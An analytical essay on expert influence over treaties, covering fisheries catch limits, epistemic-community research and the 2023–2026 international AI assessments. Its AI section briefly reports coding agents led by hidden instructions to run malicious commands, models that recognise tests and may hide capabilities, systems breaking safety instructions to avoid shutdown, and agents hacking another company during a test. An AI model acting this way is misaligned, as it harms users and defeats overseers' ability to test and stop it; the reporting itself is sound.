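Departures from scientific advice are hard to count. A committee may recommend a range, offer several options or decline to give a number, so researchers have to decide what counts as following the advice. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) compared the catch limits that ministers set for European Union waters for 2001–2015 with the scientific advice. On average, ministers exceeded the advice in about seven cases out of ten, and limits were about 20 per cent above it. Ministers set these limits in a similar way to treaty commissions, but the EU has its own courts and fisheries law, so the rate may differ in a commission.

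Studies of the treaty commissions more often score their policies and the condition of their stocks. In a 2025 study led by Gabrielle Carmine of Georgetown University, on average 56 per cent of the stocks that fleets targeted in the commissions' areas were overexploited or had collapsed as of 2018, according to Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025). Commissions with better policies did not have significantly healthier stocks. Carmine and her co-authors suggest that good policies often come too late. The result also depends on the database they used, which classifies stocks differently from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

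A shortage of scientists does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries*, a survey of 209 national fishing zones, found that 87 per cent had staff qualified to assess stocks and advise managers, but only 17 per cent took a precautionary approach to at least some of their species.

### Why commissions exceed the advice

The same commission manages the western and eastern bluefin stocks under the same convention, with advice from the same scientific committee. In 2006 the scientists calculated that a constant catch of 2,100 tonnes would let the western stock grow (ICCAT 2006). The members adopted that limit at the meeting where they set the eastern limit at twice the advised catch. They followed the western advice again in 2008. The convention's weak wording alone therefore cannot explain the eastern decision.

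One difference was the cost of cutting catches. Only a few countries fished the western stock, whereas Mediterranean governments had let their fleets expand rapidly. The campaign group WWF calculated that the purse seiners that entered service between 1997 and 2007 would together have to catch more than the entire legal limit to break even. A cut to 15,000 tonnes would have bankrupted some owners within a season or two, and only those still fishing would have benefited later. WWF wanted a smaller fleet, so its estimates should be treated with some caution, but debts on this scale would help explain why the fleet caught twice the legal limit.

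Uncertain advice is a weaker explanation. The scientists admitted that their data were poor, and governments could reasonably doubt the figure of 15,000 tonnes. But in 2008 the members set a limit 7,000 tonnes above the top of the range, and the uncertainty was no more a reason to choose a higher number than a lower one. Members can also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. In November 2026 they kept a ban on landing shortfin mako sharks from the North Atlantic, although a new assessment was more encouraging. Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026) reports that scientists still disagreed about how fast the sharks grow, and that an American proposal to resume limited fishing had too little support.

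Commissions that work by consensus often fail to act, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Global Progress Toward Implementing the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement* (2016). The eastern limit was about to expire in 2006, which probably made this worse, because governments that wanted a lower limit risked having none if the talks failed. Consensus seems to protect existing arrangements whether or not they match the science, so it can also block an increase. In July 2026 Mexico's opposition prevented agreement on higher quotas for large Pacific bluefin, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Hội nghị quốc tế không đạt đồng thuận về tăng hạn ngạch*.

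As in whaling, objections can also leave the largest fleets outside a limit. In May 2026 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission agreed on a yellowfin limit of 436,867 tonnes, below recent catches of 489,742 tonnes. It also brought back major members that had objected to earlier measures, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche* (2026), which presents the European tuna industry's view.

Misreporting did more damage in the Mediterranean than the gap between the advice and the limit. In 2007 the limit exceeded the advice by about 14,500 tonnes, and the estimated catch exceeded the limit by more than 30,000. A limit of 15,000 tonnes would have changed little without inspectors. Misreporting also weakens future advice, because false catch figures may lead scientists to misjudge the size of the stock.

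Governments still dispute what counts as catch. In 2026 the United States planned to report recreational catches of western bluefin without counting them against its quota. The European Union objected that scientists had based the limit on all deaths from fishing, including deaths from recreational fishing.

ICCAT's member states send their own experts to its scientific committee, and the 1950s whaling committee shows that such experts may soften their advice to suit governments. This would make the published advice too generous and so narrow the gap between advice and limit. It cannot explain why governments rejected advice to halve the catch. The southern bluefin commission guards against government influence on its advice with an independent chairman and a panel of outside scientists.

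### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Members have less opportunity to bargain over a catch limit if they agree on the formula for setting it before they know the result. Fisheries scientists call such a formula a management procedure, and it works like the one that the whaling commission's scientists had developed by the early 1990s. Scientists test it on simulated stocks, including some that breed poorly or that fleets secretly overfish, while the commissioners choose the goal and the acceptable risk. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2019), the second outside review of ICCAT, in 2016, made eight recommendations for replacing improvised yearly limits with this approach.

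Suppose the members let fleets take 10 per cent of a stock when it weighs 100,000 tonnes or more, and nothing when it weighs 20,000 or less. Between those points the percentage falls in a straight line:

permitted share = 10% × (stock − 20,000) ÷ 80,000

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Permitted share | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
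| 40,000 | 2.5% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0 |

When the stock falls by 40 per cent, from 100,000 to 60,000 tonnes, the limit falls by 70 per cent, from 10,000 to 3,000 tonnes. If the members kept the old limit, the fleets would take a sixth of the remaining fish. Most real procedures also restrict how much the limit can change at once, because boat owners want to plan ahead. If this rule allowed a cut of at most 35 per cent, the next limit would be 6,500 tonnes, and the stock would have less protection.

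The southern bluefin tuna commission was an unlikely pioneer of setting catch limits by an agreed procedure. Its members had failed to agree on a limit for several years around 2000. The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries mentions two joint reviews by Australia and Japan, which the members considered in July 2006. The evidence suggested large unreported catches over many years. By 2009 the spawning stock was at roughly 5 per cent of its original size, and the members cut the limit by a fifth. In 2011 they adopted a procedure, based on catch rates and an aerial survey of young fish, with a 70 per cent chance of rebuilding the stock to 20 per cent of its original size by 2035. They have based their limits on the procedure since then, and in the first years they raised the catch more slowly than it allowed. In 2019 they replaced the formula, partly because the aerial survey had ended, but kept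 the approach. The limit rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 in 2024.

This is a better record than ICCAT's before 2010, and the members achieved it under a convention that requires unanimity and allows no objections. The outside scientists and the corrected catch data may have helped as much as the formula did.

ICCAT adopted its procedure for both Atlantic bluefin stocks in 2022 and used it to set the limits for 2023–2025 (NOAA Fisheries). The rule allows fleets to catch a fixed proportion of the fish estimated to be in each area. The limit therefore falls in proportion to the stock, whereas in the example above it falls faster. According to One Angler's Voyage (2025), an American fishing blog, the rule is meant to give at least a 60 per cent probability that each stock stays healthy and is not overfished.

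So far both bluefin procedures have mostly allowed larger catches, which makes them easy for governments to follow. Neither has yet required a cut as large as the one governments refused in 2006, and members could still vote to abandon a procedure that did.

A formula also leaves countries to argue over their shares. In 2025 ICCAT's members spent so long negotiating bluefin quotas that they made less progress on other reforms, according to *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025) by ISSF, a foundation that promotes sustainable tuna fishing. If countries do not divide the limit, the fleets may ignore it. In 2016 the Indian Ocean commission adopted a rule for skipjack consistent with scientific advice (Saving Seafood, 2016). The rule set a limit of about 470,000 tonnes for 2018, but no country had a quota, and the fleets caught more than 600,000 tonnes.

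## How researchers have tested whether experts change treaties

Governments often follow scientific advice when it requires little sacrifice. A researcher who only counted matches between advice and decisions would credit scientists with the Atlantic tuna commission's 2006 limit for western bluefin, although few countries fished that stock and they may have had little reason to refuse. Studies of treaty texts face the same problem, because governments tend to listen to experts who propose what they already want.

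Suppose that treaty texts follow expert advice in 10 of 20 negotiations, but that in 8 of those 10 cases, governments favoured the proposal before any expert made it. Researchers can test the experts' influence only in the other 12 negotiations, and the text followed the advice in 2 of them. The success rate falls from a half to a sixth. Real negotiations are harder to sort, because a government's early position may be vague, divided or secret, and experts may have shaped it years before.

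### What each method can establish

Researchers have used four main methods. Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from drafts, minutes and letters.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process tracing in one case | who proposed a phrase, and whether a government changed its position before or after the advice | cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere |
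| Comparison of a few cases | whether outcomes differ where experts were more active or more united | the cases usually differ in other ways too |
| Coded dataset | whether a pattern holds across many agreements | coders must reduce a long negotiation to a few scores |
| Interviews | what officials believed, and conversations that left no record | people forget, and may exaggerate their own part |

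Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, reviewed research on the sets of rules by which states govern particular issues. They thought arguments about epistemic communities needed much more development before anyone could test them properly. Most research consisted of single cases or small comparisons. Similar agreements could also arise in different ways, since one powerful state may supply the rules or several states of similar power may bargain over them. Looking for one condition present in every success would therefore probably fail. Knowledge and power also affect each other, because a new technology can strengthen a country's bargaining position and a powerful country can fund better research.

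Levy and colleagues therefore recommended careful process tracing, but they were also planning a database in which specialists on each agreement would answer the same questions. Breitmeier, Young and Zürn published the results in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006), which covers 23 environmental regimes. Such a database can show whether agreements work better when people understand the problem well. It is less useful for measuring experts' influence, because governments that already want a treaty may pay for the research that improves understanding.

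### Adler on the missile-defence treaty

Much of the debate concerns a collection of case studies that Haas edited for the journal *International Organization* (1992). Its subjects included CFCs, whaling, banking rules, trade in services and the economic settlement after the Second World War. The cases differ in how well they separate the experts' influence from governments' earlier wishes. Governments had not discussed services as a trade matter before a group of specialists persuaded them to include services in trade talks. For the post-war settlement, by contrast, Dunlop points out that policymakers assembled the experts because they already wanted to move away from unregulated free trade.

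Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied nuclear arms control. He argued that because leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, their expectations about one depended on theories and models. American strategists had theorised that missile defences could make war more likely. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles and defences that can stop 100. Against a full attack, these defences are almost useless. But if one country strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's missiles, it can stop the 100 that remain. Defences therefore make a first strike more tempting, and give each side a reason to build more missiles in response.

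In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Adler argued that the treaty embodied the strategists' ideas. In his account, experts who began as a national group worked out the theory, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler describes the experts as several factions that shared enough common ground to oppose their rivals.

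To support this, he traced the ideas from the strategists' theories into policy and identified what the experts did at each stage. According to extracts in the blog post *Adler* (2008), they prepared a coherent negotiating agenda, thought through bargaining positions, researched verification, and suggested reviews after signature and conditions for withdrawal. The treaty does provide for a review every five years and allow withdrawal at six months' notice. The extracts also say that many arms controllers became full partners of politicians and officials in making policy, and that the community passed its ideas to the Soviet Union.

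The treaty matches the theory well. The historian James Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fitted the vision of Thomas Schelling, one of the leading theorists, who complained in 1985 that arms control had since "gone off the tracks". But people who rejected the theory could also have supported the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage together. The American government also had a domestic reason to bargain, because a 1969 attempt in the Senate to stop its missile-defence system had failed only on a tied vote.

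The claim about the Soviet Union is the most interesting part of Adler's argument, because the American government did not choose Soviet officials' advisers. The Soviet position did change after 1967, when the premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending anti-missile systems in public. However, fear of an expensive race against better American technology could explain the change just as well. Private Soviet papers that used the strategists' argument before the talks began would be much stronger evidence than the treaty's wording.

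### Sebenius on experts as a coalition

In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, published in the same collection, Sebenius (1992) objected that Haas's approach had almost no theory of bargaining. He described an epistemic community as a "natural" coalition of believers who want their policy adopted more than money or other material gains. To succeed, they must become a winning coalition, which usually means finding allies who do not share all their beliefs.

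Sebenius's argument relies on the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose one government will cut a pollutant by at most 20 per cent, and another will not sign unless the cut is at least 30 per cent, so no agreement is possible. If experts convince the first government that the damage is worse than it thought, it may accept a cut of up to 40 per cent, which creates a zone between 30 and 40. Haas's account explains why the first government's limit moved, but not whether the treaty will require 31 per cent or 39. That depends on each side's alternatives, what other issues are being negotiated and who can credibly walk away. He therefore thought that researchers should study knowledge and power together instead of treating them as rival explanations.

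If Haas is right, officials should change their explanation of the problem before they change their position, and keep the new position even when nobody offers them anything for it. If bargaining matters more, support should grow when somebody adds money or drops a demand, even though the evidence has not changed, and shrink when an important ally leaves. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers need dated internal ministry papers and a record of what governments traded.

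Few cases fit only one account. UNEP gave poorer Mediterranean countries training and instruments, which looks like coalition building. Adler and Haas themselves noted that the ecologists had designed a programme broad enough that other groups could gain from supporting it. The later changes in Algeria and Egypt, where marine scientists gained influence, fit Haas's account better. Gardiner's sediment formula fits Sebenius's account because it helped a coalition of governments defend a claim they had already made.

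### General objections and replies

Critics say that researchers chose cases in which experts had succeeded, although the 1992 collection did include whaling, where governments repeatedly overruled their scientists. Dunlop calls Haas's cases "extreme examples" that show the most influence experts can have. She suggests studying what officials learned, because experts usually affect policy only indirectly. This helps researchers notice smaller effects, but officials can learn a great deal without changing a treaty's text. Studies of treaty texts would do better to choose cases by subject, before knowing how they ended.

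Anthony Zito, a later researcher who was sceptical of the theory, deliberately gave it an easy test. He studied acid-rain policy in the European Union, where experts have many points of access to decision-makers. He found that experts could have influence, mainly at early stages when nobody yet knew the costs of change. Because an easy test is most informative when the theory fails it, we can conclude little from his result about settings where experts have less access.

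Few studies check for the shared beliefs that define an epistemic community, so it is often unclear who belongs to one. A researcher who decides on the members after seeing the result can leave out the experts who lost. Interviews and surveys can prevent this if the researcher conducts them before the result is known. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposes asking whether the members trained or worked together, whether they meet informally, and whether their committee does more than its official task requires.

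Experts also disagree with one another. Dunlop found that European and American experts interpreted the same evidence on cattle growth hormones differently, and that each side used its own experts to justify its policy. Jeremy Youde described a "counter-epistemic community" in South Africa that rejected the prevailing account of AIDS and recommended radically different policies. Haas had expected such disputes, so they do not refute his argument, but researchers must still explain why officials listened to one group rather than another. Officials may have listened to the group whose advice matched what they already wanted.

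Ronald Krebs objects that Haas's followers underestimate power. He accepts that experts may dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders turn to them to understand the basic issues of international politics. Cross replies that many experts work inside governments, where they have direct access to decisions. This answers the doubt about access but makes influence harder to measure, because when an expert is also a senior official, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the government followed that person's knowledge or authority.

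Politics can also shape the knowledge itself, as Litfin argued about ozone. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union that found their policy preferences varied with their country and their left-right politics. Haas can accept part of this because his definition includes shared values. The finding is a bigger problem for his account if experts present a preference as a technical conclusion. Researchers can look for this by checking whether the experts' advice changed when the evidence did.

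### Cross on internal cohesion

Cross thinks that researchers have spent too long asking whether an epistemic community exists and too little asking how strong it is. Her main hypothesis is that a more cohesive group will be more persuasive. She proposes four measures, each running from weak to strong:

- how competitively the profession selects its members and how thoroughly it trains them;
- how often they meet, and whether they also meet informally in small groups;
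- how far they share professional norms, such as ways of reaching consensus;
- whether they have a common culture, including a sense of purpose and identity.

Members with strong ties can disagree about the substance and still reach a common position. Cross's examples come from the European Union. When instructions from their capitals would break an existing consensus, senior military officers there sometimes skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

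Haas emphasised crises, but Cross argues that uncertainty is almost constant in international politics, so experts may also influence policy gradually and in quiet periods. In her view, a crisis makes governments more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily to follow their advice.

Her summary of earlier research lists other conditions that favour experts, including access to top decision-makers, divided opponents, good quantitative data, and goals compatible with existing institutional norms. The last condition raises the original problem again. Experts will do better when they ask for something close to what the institution already does, but this success is weak evidence that they changed anything.

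Cross's article proposes the cohesion hypothesis without testing it across a set of treaties. The seismologists who designed the test-ban network fit the hypothesis well, since they worked together for two decades and most of their design entered the treaty. In 1993, however, the whaling commission declined to adopt a procedure its scientists had backed unanimously, which does not fit. Cross could attribute this failure to the higher political barriers in whaling, but researchers who measure such barriers only after seeing who won can explain away any failure. Cohesion can also result from success, because governments are more willing to pay for regular meetings of a group they find useful.

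### Comparing advisory bodies and assessments

Andresen, Skodvin and colleagues (2000), in *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes*, compared scientific advice on whaling, marine pollution, acid rain, ozone and climate. They found a tension between integrity and involvement, because scientists need enough independence to be believed but also enough contact with policymakers to answer the questions that matter to policymakers. How an advisory body is organised can help balance the two, but it cannot remove a serious conflict of interest between governments.

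A larger project, based at Harvard, compared many assessments, from global reports on climate to advice for local water managers. Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *Global Environmental Assessments*. They concluded that an assessment is more likely to influence people who regard it as

- relevant, because it bears on a decision they face (the researchers' own word is "salient");
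- credible, because they trust its evidence and methods;
- legitimate, because they think its authors treated their views and interests fairly.

Different users may judge the same report differently. In the 1987 ozone talks, the model comparison at Würzburg made the predictions more credible to many delegations, but Japan complained about being excluded, which was an objection about legitimacy.

Improving one quality can harm another, a trade-off Cash and colleagues described in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). For example, the climate panel's line-by-line approval makes its summaries more legitimate to governments, but it also let governments delete graphs that many readers would have found relevant.

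The finding is useful for designing an assessment, but researchers can easily apply it circularly. If they infer that a report was legitimate because governments used it, they cannot then cite legitimacy as the reason governments used it. They need to ask governments whether the report is legitimate before those governments decide whether to use it. Even then, a government that dislikes a conclusion may call the process unfair, so its stated reason may not be its real one.

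Recent statistical work mostly examines what treaties achieve, rather than who influenced their wording. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) brought together 224 studies and found consistent success only in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature it found that might improve results. A well-drafted annex may therefore change little if nobody enforces it, which is a reason not to treat expert wording as a benefit in itself. But the study did not measure how far experts had shaped each text, so it cannot show whether their involvement helps. The 2025 comparison of fisheries commissions has a similar limit, because it did not record what governments had wanted before they heard the scientists.

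## International scientific assessments of AI, 2023–2026

Since 2023 governments have backed two international assessments of AI, although they have not opened talks on a worldwide AI treaty. The first, the International AI Safety Report, came out of a summit in Britain. The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Experts control the text of both, whereas governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line. The AI experts can therefore publish faster, but a government that dislikes their findings can more easily say it never agreed to them.

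### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The 30 nations attending commissioned a scientific report, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. Britain took the lead in organising it. The PR Newswire press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* names the British government as the commissioner and its AI Security Institute as host of the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and machine-learning pioneer, chairs the report.

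The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. A short "Key Update" on new capabilities followed in October. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task. These risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The first edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

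More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel comment on a full draft. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, nominate members of the panel, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it, so governments cannot delete graphs from the report as they did from the climate panel's summary in 2014.

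The United States supported the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed, and the list of nominating countries does not include it.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* without a vote on 26 August 2025. The document provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general holds an open call and recommends 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need.

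The panel may not assess military AI, and the drafts show how diplomats tightened this limit. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier UN agreement. The third added that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. By July the draft limited the panel's own activities to the non-military domain, and the final resolution does the same. The limit was a political choice, since a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army.

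Governments were less united when they appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the list 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", though two of its 40 members are American.

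The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Ressa said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point.

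Five days later, governments discussed the report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution had created. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary, but no treaty is negotiated there. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, and the results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to present its next annual report at that second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

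### Comparison with the climate panel

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | the chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | the General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | an elected bureau chooses authors, mostly from governments' nominees |
| Who approves the text | the writers and the chair | the 40 members, by broad consensus | governments, line by line for the summary |
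| How often it reports | yearly so far, with short updates | yearly, with briefs | a full assessment every five to nine years, with special reports |
| May it recommend policy? | no | no | no |
| Which negotiation it serves | none; it informs a series of AI summits | none yet; it informs the Global Dialogue | the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement |

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, warns in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) that bodies like the panel lose authority if they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The Safety Report relies mainly on its experts' credibility. The UN panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy because the Assembly appointed its members, who come from 37 countries. But the resolution establishing the panel does not provide for governments to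 debate each sentence with the authors, a process that taught many officials about climate change.

The two AI assessments often agree, but they are not independent. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also on the panel. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two reports on such points therefore does not give negotiators separate confirmation.

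### What a treaty drafter could use

Drafters could use the definitions most directly. The United Nations panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act by itself towards goals, using the tools available to it. It also distinguishes between two kinds of model that people often call "open". The developer of an open-weight model releases the final weights, the numbers the model has learned in training, so others can adapt the model but not reproduce it. The developer of an open-source model also releases some of what others need to reproduce it, such as the training data.

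Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use it or take it back. A treaty duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would therefore work only for models that developers keep under their control. The panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse as much higher for those models than for open-weight ones, but still insufficient.

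In September 2026 the panel published a report on AI agents that defined "loss of control" as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*). A treaty drafter would still have to decide what "reliably" means, for example whether a system may ignore one in a thousand orders to stop.

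The assessments contain no threshold that drafters could copy into a treaty the way negotiators copied the ozone depletion potentials in 1987. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some developers restrict the release of models that exceed a set level of risk, but the UN panel notes that the companies define these levels themselves, without standard tests or outside checks. A treaty could require companies to set and publish thresholds, but governments that wanted a common threshold would have to choose it without an agreed scientific basis.

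Much of the evidence on safeguards shows which clauses would be weak:

- Attackers made widely used AI coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts, by hiding instructions in material the agents read.
- Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content help people to identify it, but skilled users can remove them, as The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* notes in its account of the Safety Report.
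- A human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve results. The UN panel found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that inspectors could measure.

A treaty that required only "human oversight" would be like the Mediterranean governments' promise to "endeavour" to monitor pollution, because almost any government could claim to comply.

Good evidence supports some safeguards. In a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48 per cent, and a tutoring version that gave guided hints raised them by 127 per cent. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, and the guided version reduced this harm. The trial tested one design in one subject, so it provides little evidence about safeguards against cyberattacks.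 But comparisons of this kind would help a drafter choose between two rules.

The word "verification" could cause confusion in a treaty. The UN panel uses it for checking that an AI system works as intended, whereas in the test-ban treaty it means checking that governments keep their promises. The panel describes several methods for checking a system:

- Evaluators can give it realistic tasks to carry out instead of questions with known answers.
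- They can read the reasoning steps that the model writes before it answers, if these steps reflect what the model is really doing.
- They can train a second program on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest.
- After release, developers and regulators can track how people use the system and collect reports of serious incidents.

These methods could show that a known model is dangerous, but a treaty would need other ways to detect whether a government was secretly training a new model.

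### Where the assessments record disagreement

Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by more than a factor of ten. The most cautious estimate in the UN panel's report is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. Other estimates are that total output will be 5 to 7 per cent higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Findings on jobs also differ. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent in relative terms, while a Danish study found almost no effect. The panel suggests that different institutions may explain the difference, but the two studies also cover different workers.

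Experts are also uncertain about the dangers. The Safety Report concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether AI had helped cyberattackers more than defenders. The UN panel says that AI is lowering the skill needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists poorly understand how large the risk is. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A treaty based on any one of these forecasts could turn out far too strict or far too weak.

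Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel's summary mentions only that the evidence may arrive too late. The panel's report also comes close to recommending policy in places. For instance, it says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuing talks between developers, scientists and governments. These may be sensible ideas, but a government accusing the UN of overreach could quote them.

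### Evidence that dates within months

One study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The ozone treaty requires an assessment at least every four years. If AI were assessed every four years and the trend continued, the length would double about seven to twelve times between assessments, making the tasks at least a hundred times longer. A limit that governments based on the first assessment would probably be useless well before the second.

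Test results change just as fast. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. The UN panel warned that its figures for AI agents doing research were already a minimum, because newer models had appeared since the tests. It also found that models increasingly score almost full marks on standard tests, so these tests can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

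Short updates are the main remedy. The July report described AI systems that had broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. The panel's report on AI agents reached the General Assembly about two months later. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system for the first time that summer.

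Two months is fast for an international body, but authors who write quickly have less time to consult people in poorer countries. This is one of the arguments for a slower timetable at the climate panel. A brief also cannot change a treaty, so governments would have to put any numbers in an annex that they could amend quickly.

### Data and experts from the companies

Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. The UN panel reports that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results developers choose to share. As with the seismologists' summary measurements, outsiders who see only a company's published test score have to trust whoever produced it. To check the score, they need access to the model itself and, for some methods, to its internal activity.

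The UN panel favours independent testing of AI models, as is done for medicines and aircraft, and deeper access for trusted evaluators. Access to unreleased models would also let assessors examine dangers before the public is exposed to them. But the resolution gives the panel no right to demand access, and companies have trade secrets to protect. Governments may also restrict access to the most powerful models on national security grounds. Even with full access, evaluators could be misled. Both assessments report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the UN panel adds that a model might then hide what it can do.

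Experts with industry ties present a different problem. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the Safety Report, but none of its writers lists a major AI developer as an employer. The UN panel includes people from the private sector, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel's July report lists each member's country but not their employer.

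Excluding experts from industry would deprive the UN's AI panel of knowledge that few outsiders have, as the ozone treaty's technology panel found with industrial engineers. The UN resolution on the panel requires members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term. The UN must publish donations to the panel, which may come from companies, but the resolution does not require it to publish members' disclosures. Publishing those too would let governments judge whether a finding suited a member's employer.

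### Governments that reject the exercise

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI systems, and China has 15 per cent. A treaty on advanced AI would do little without the United States, which has opposed the UN panel and did not back the second Safety Report. The US delegate said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The panel may only assess research, so it cannot dictate anything, but the United States also objects to the UN as the place for such talks, and better evidence would not answer that objection.

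Governments can also use the findings in other forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in 2026 in which the G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN held its Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared for its own AI conference in Shanghai, where it is building up a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. American negotiators could use the panel's definitions or test results at any of these meetings without accepting its authority. American scientists and companies have contributed to both assessments despite their government's position, so the government's advisers would at least be familiar with the evidence.

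The UN panel's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. By then the panel will probably have published only one full annual report.

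## Expert influence on the text of AI agreements, 2019–2026

Experts have already influenced the wording of a regional treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, defines an "AI system" in words that came from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. (The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.)

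### How the OECD definition reached a treaty

In 2018 the OECD asked more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to help it write principles for AI. Its member governments adopted them in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation that also defined "AI system". They revised the definition on 8 November 2023, partly to cover systems that generate text and images, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

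| | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | Council of Europe 2024 | EU AI Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | makes outputs | "infers" from input how to generate outputs | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 |
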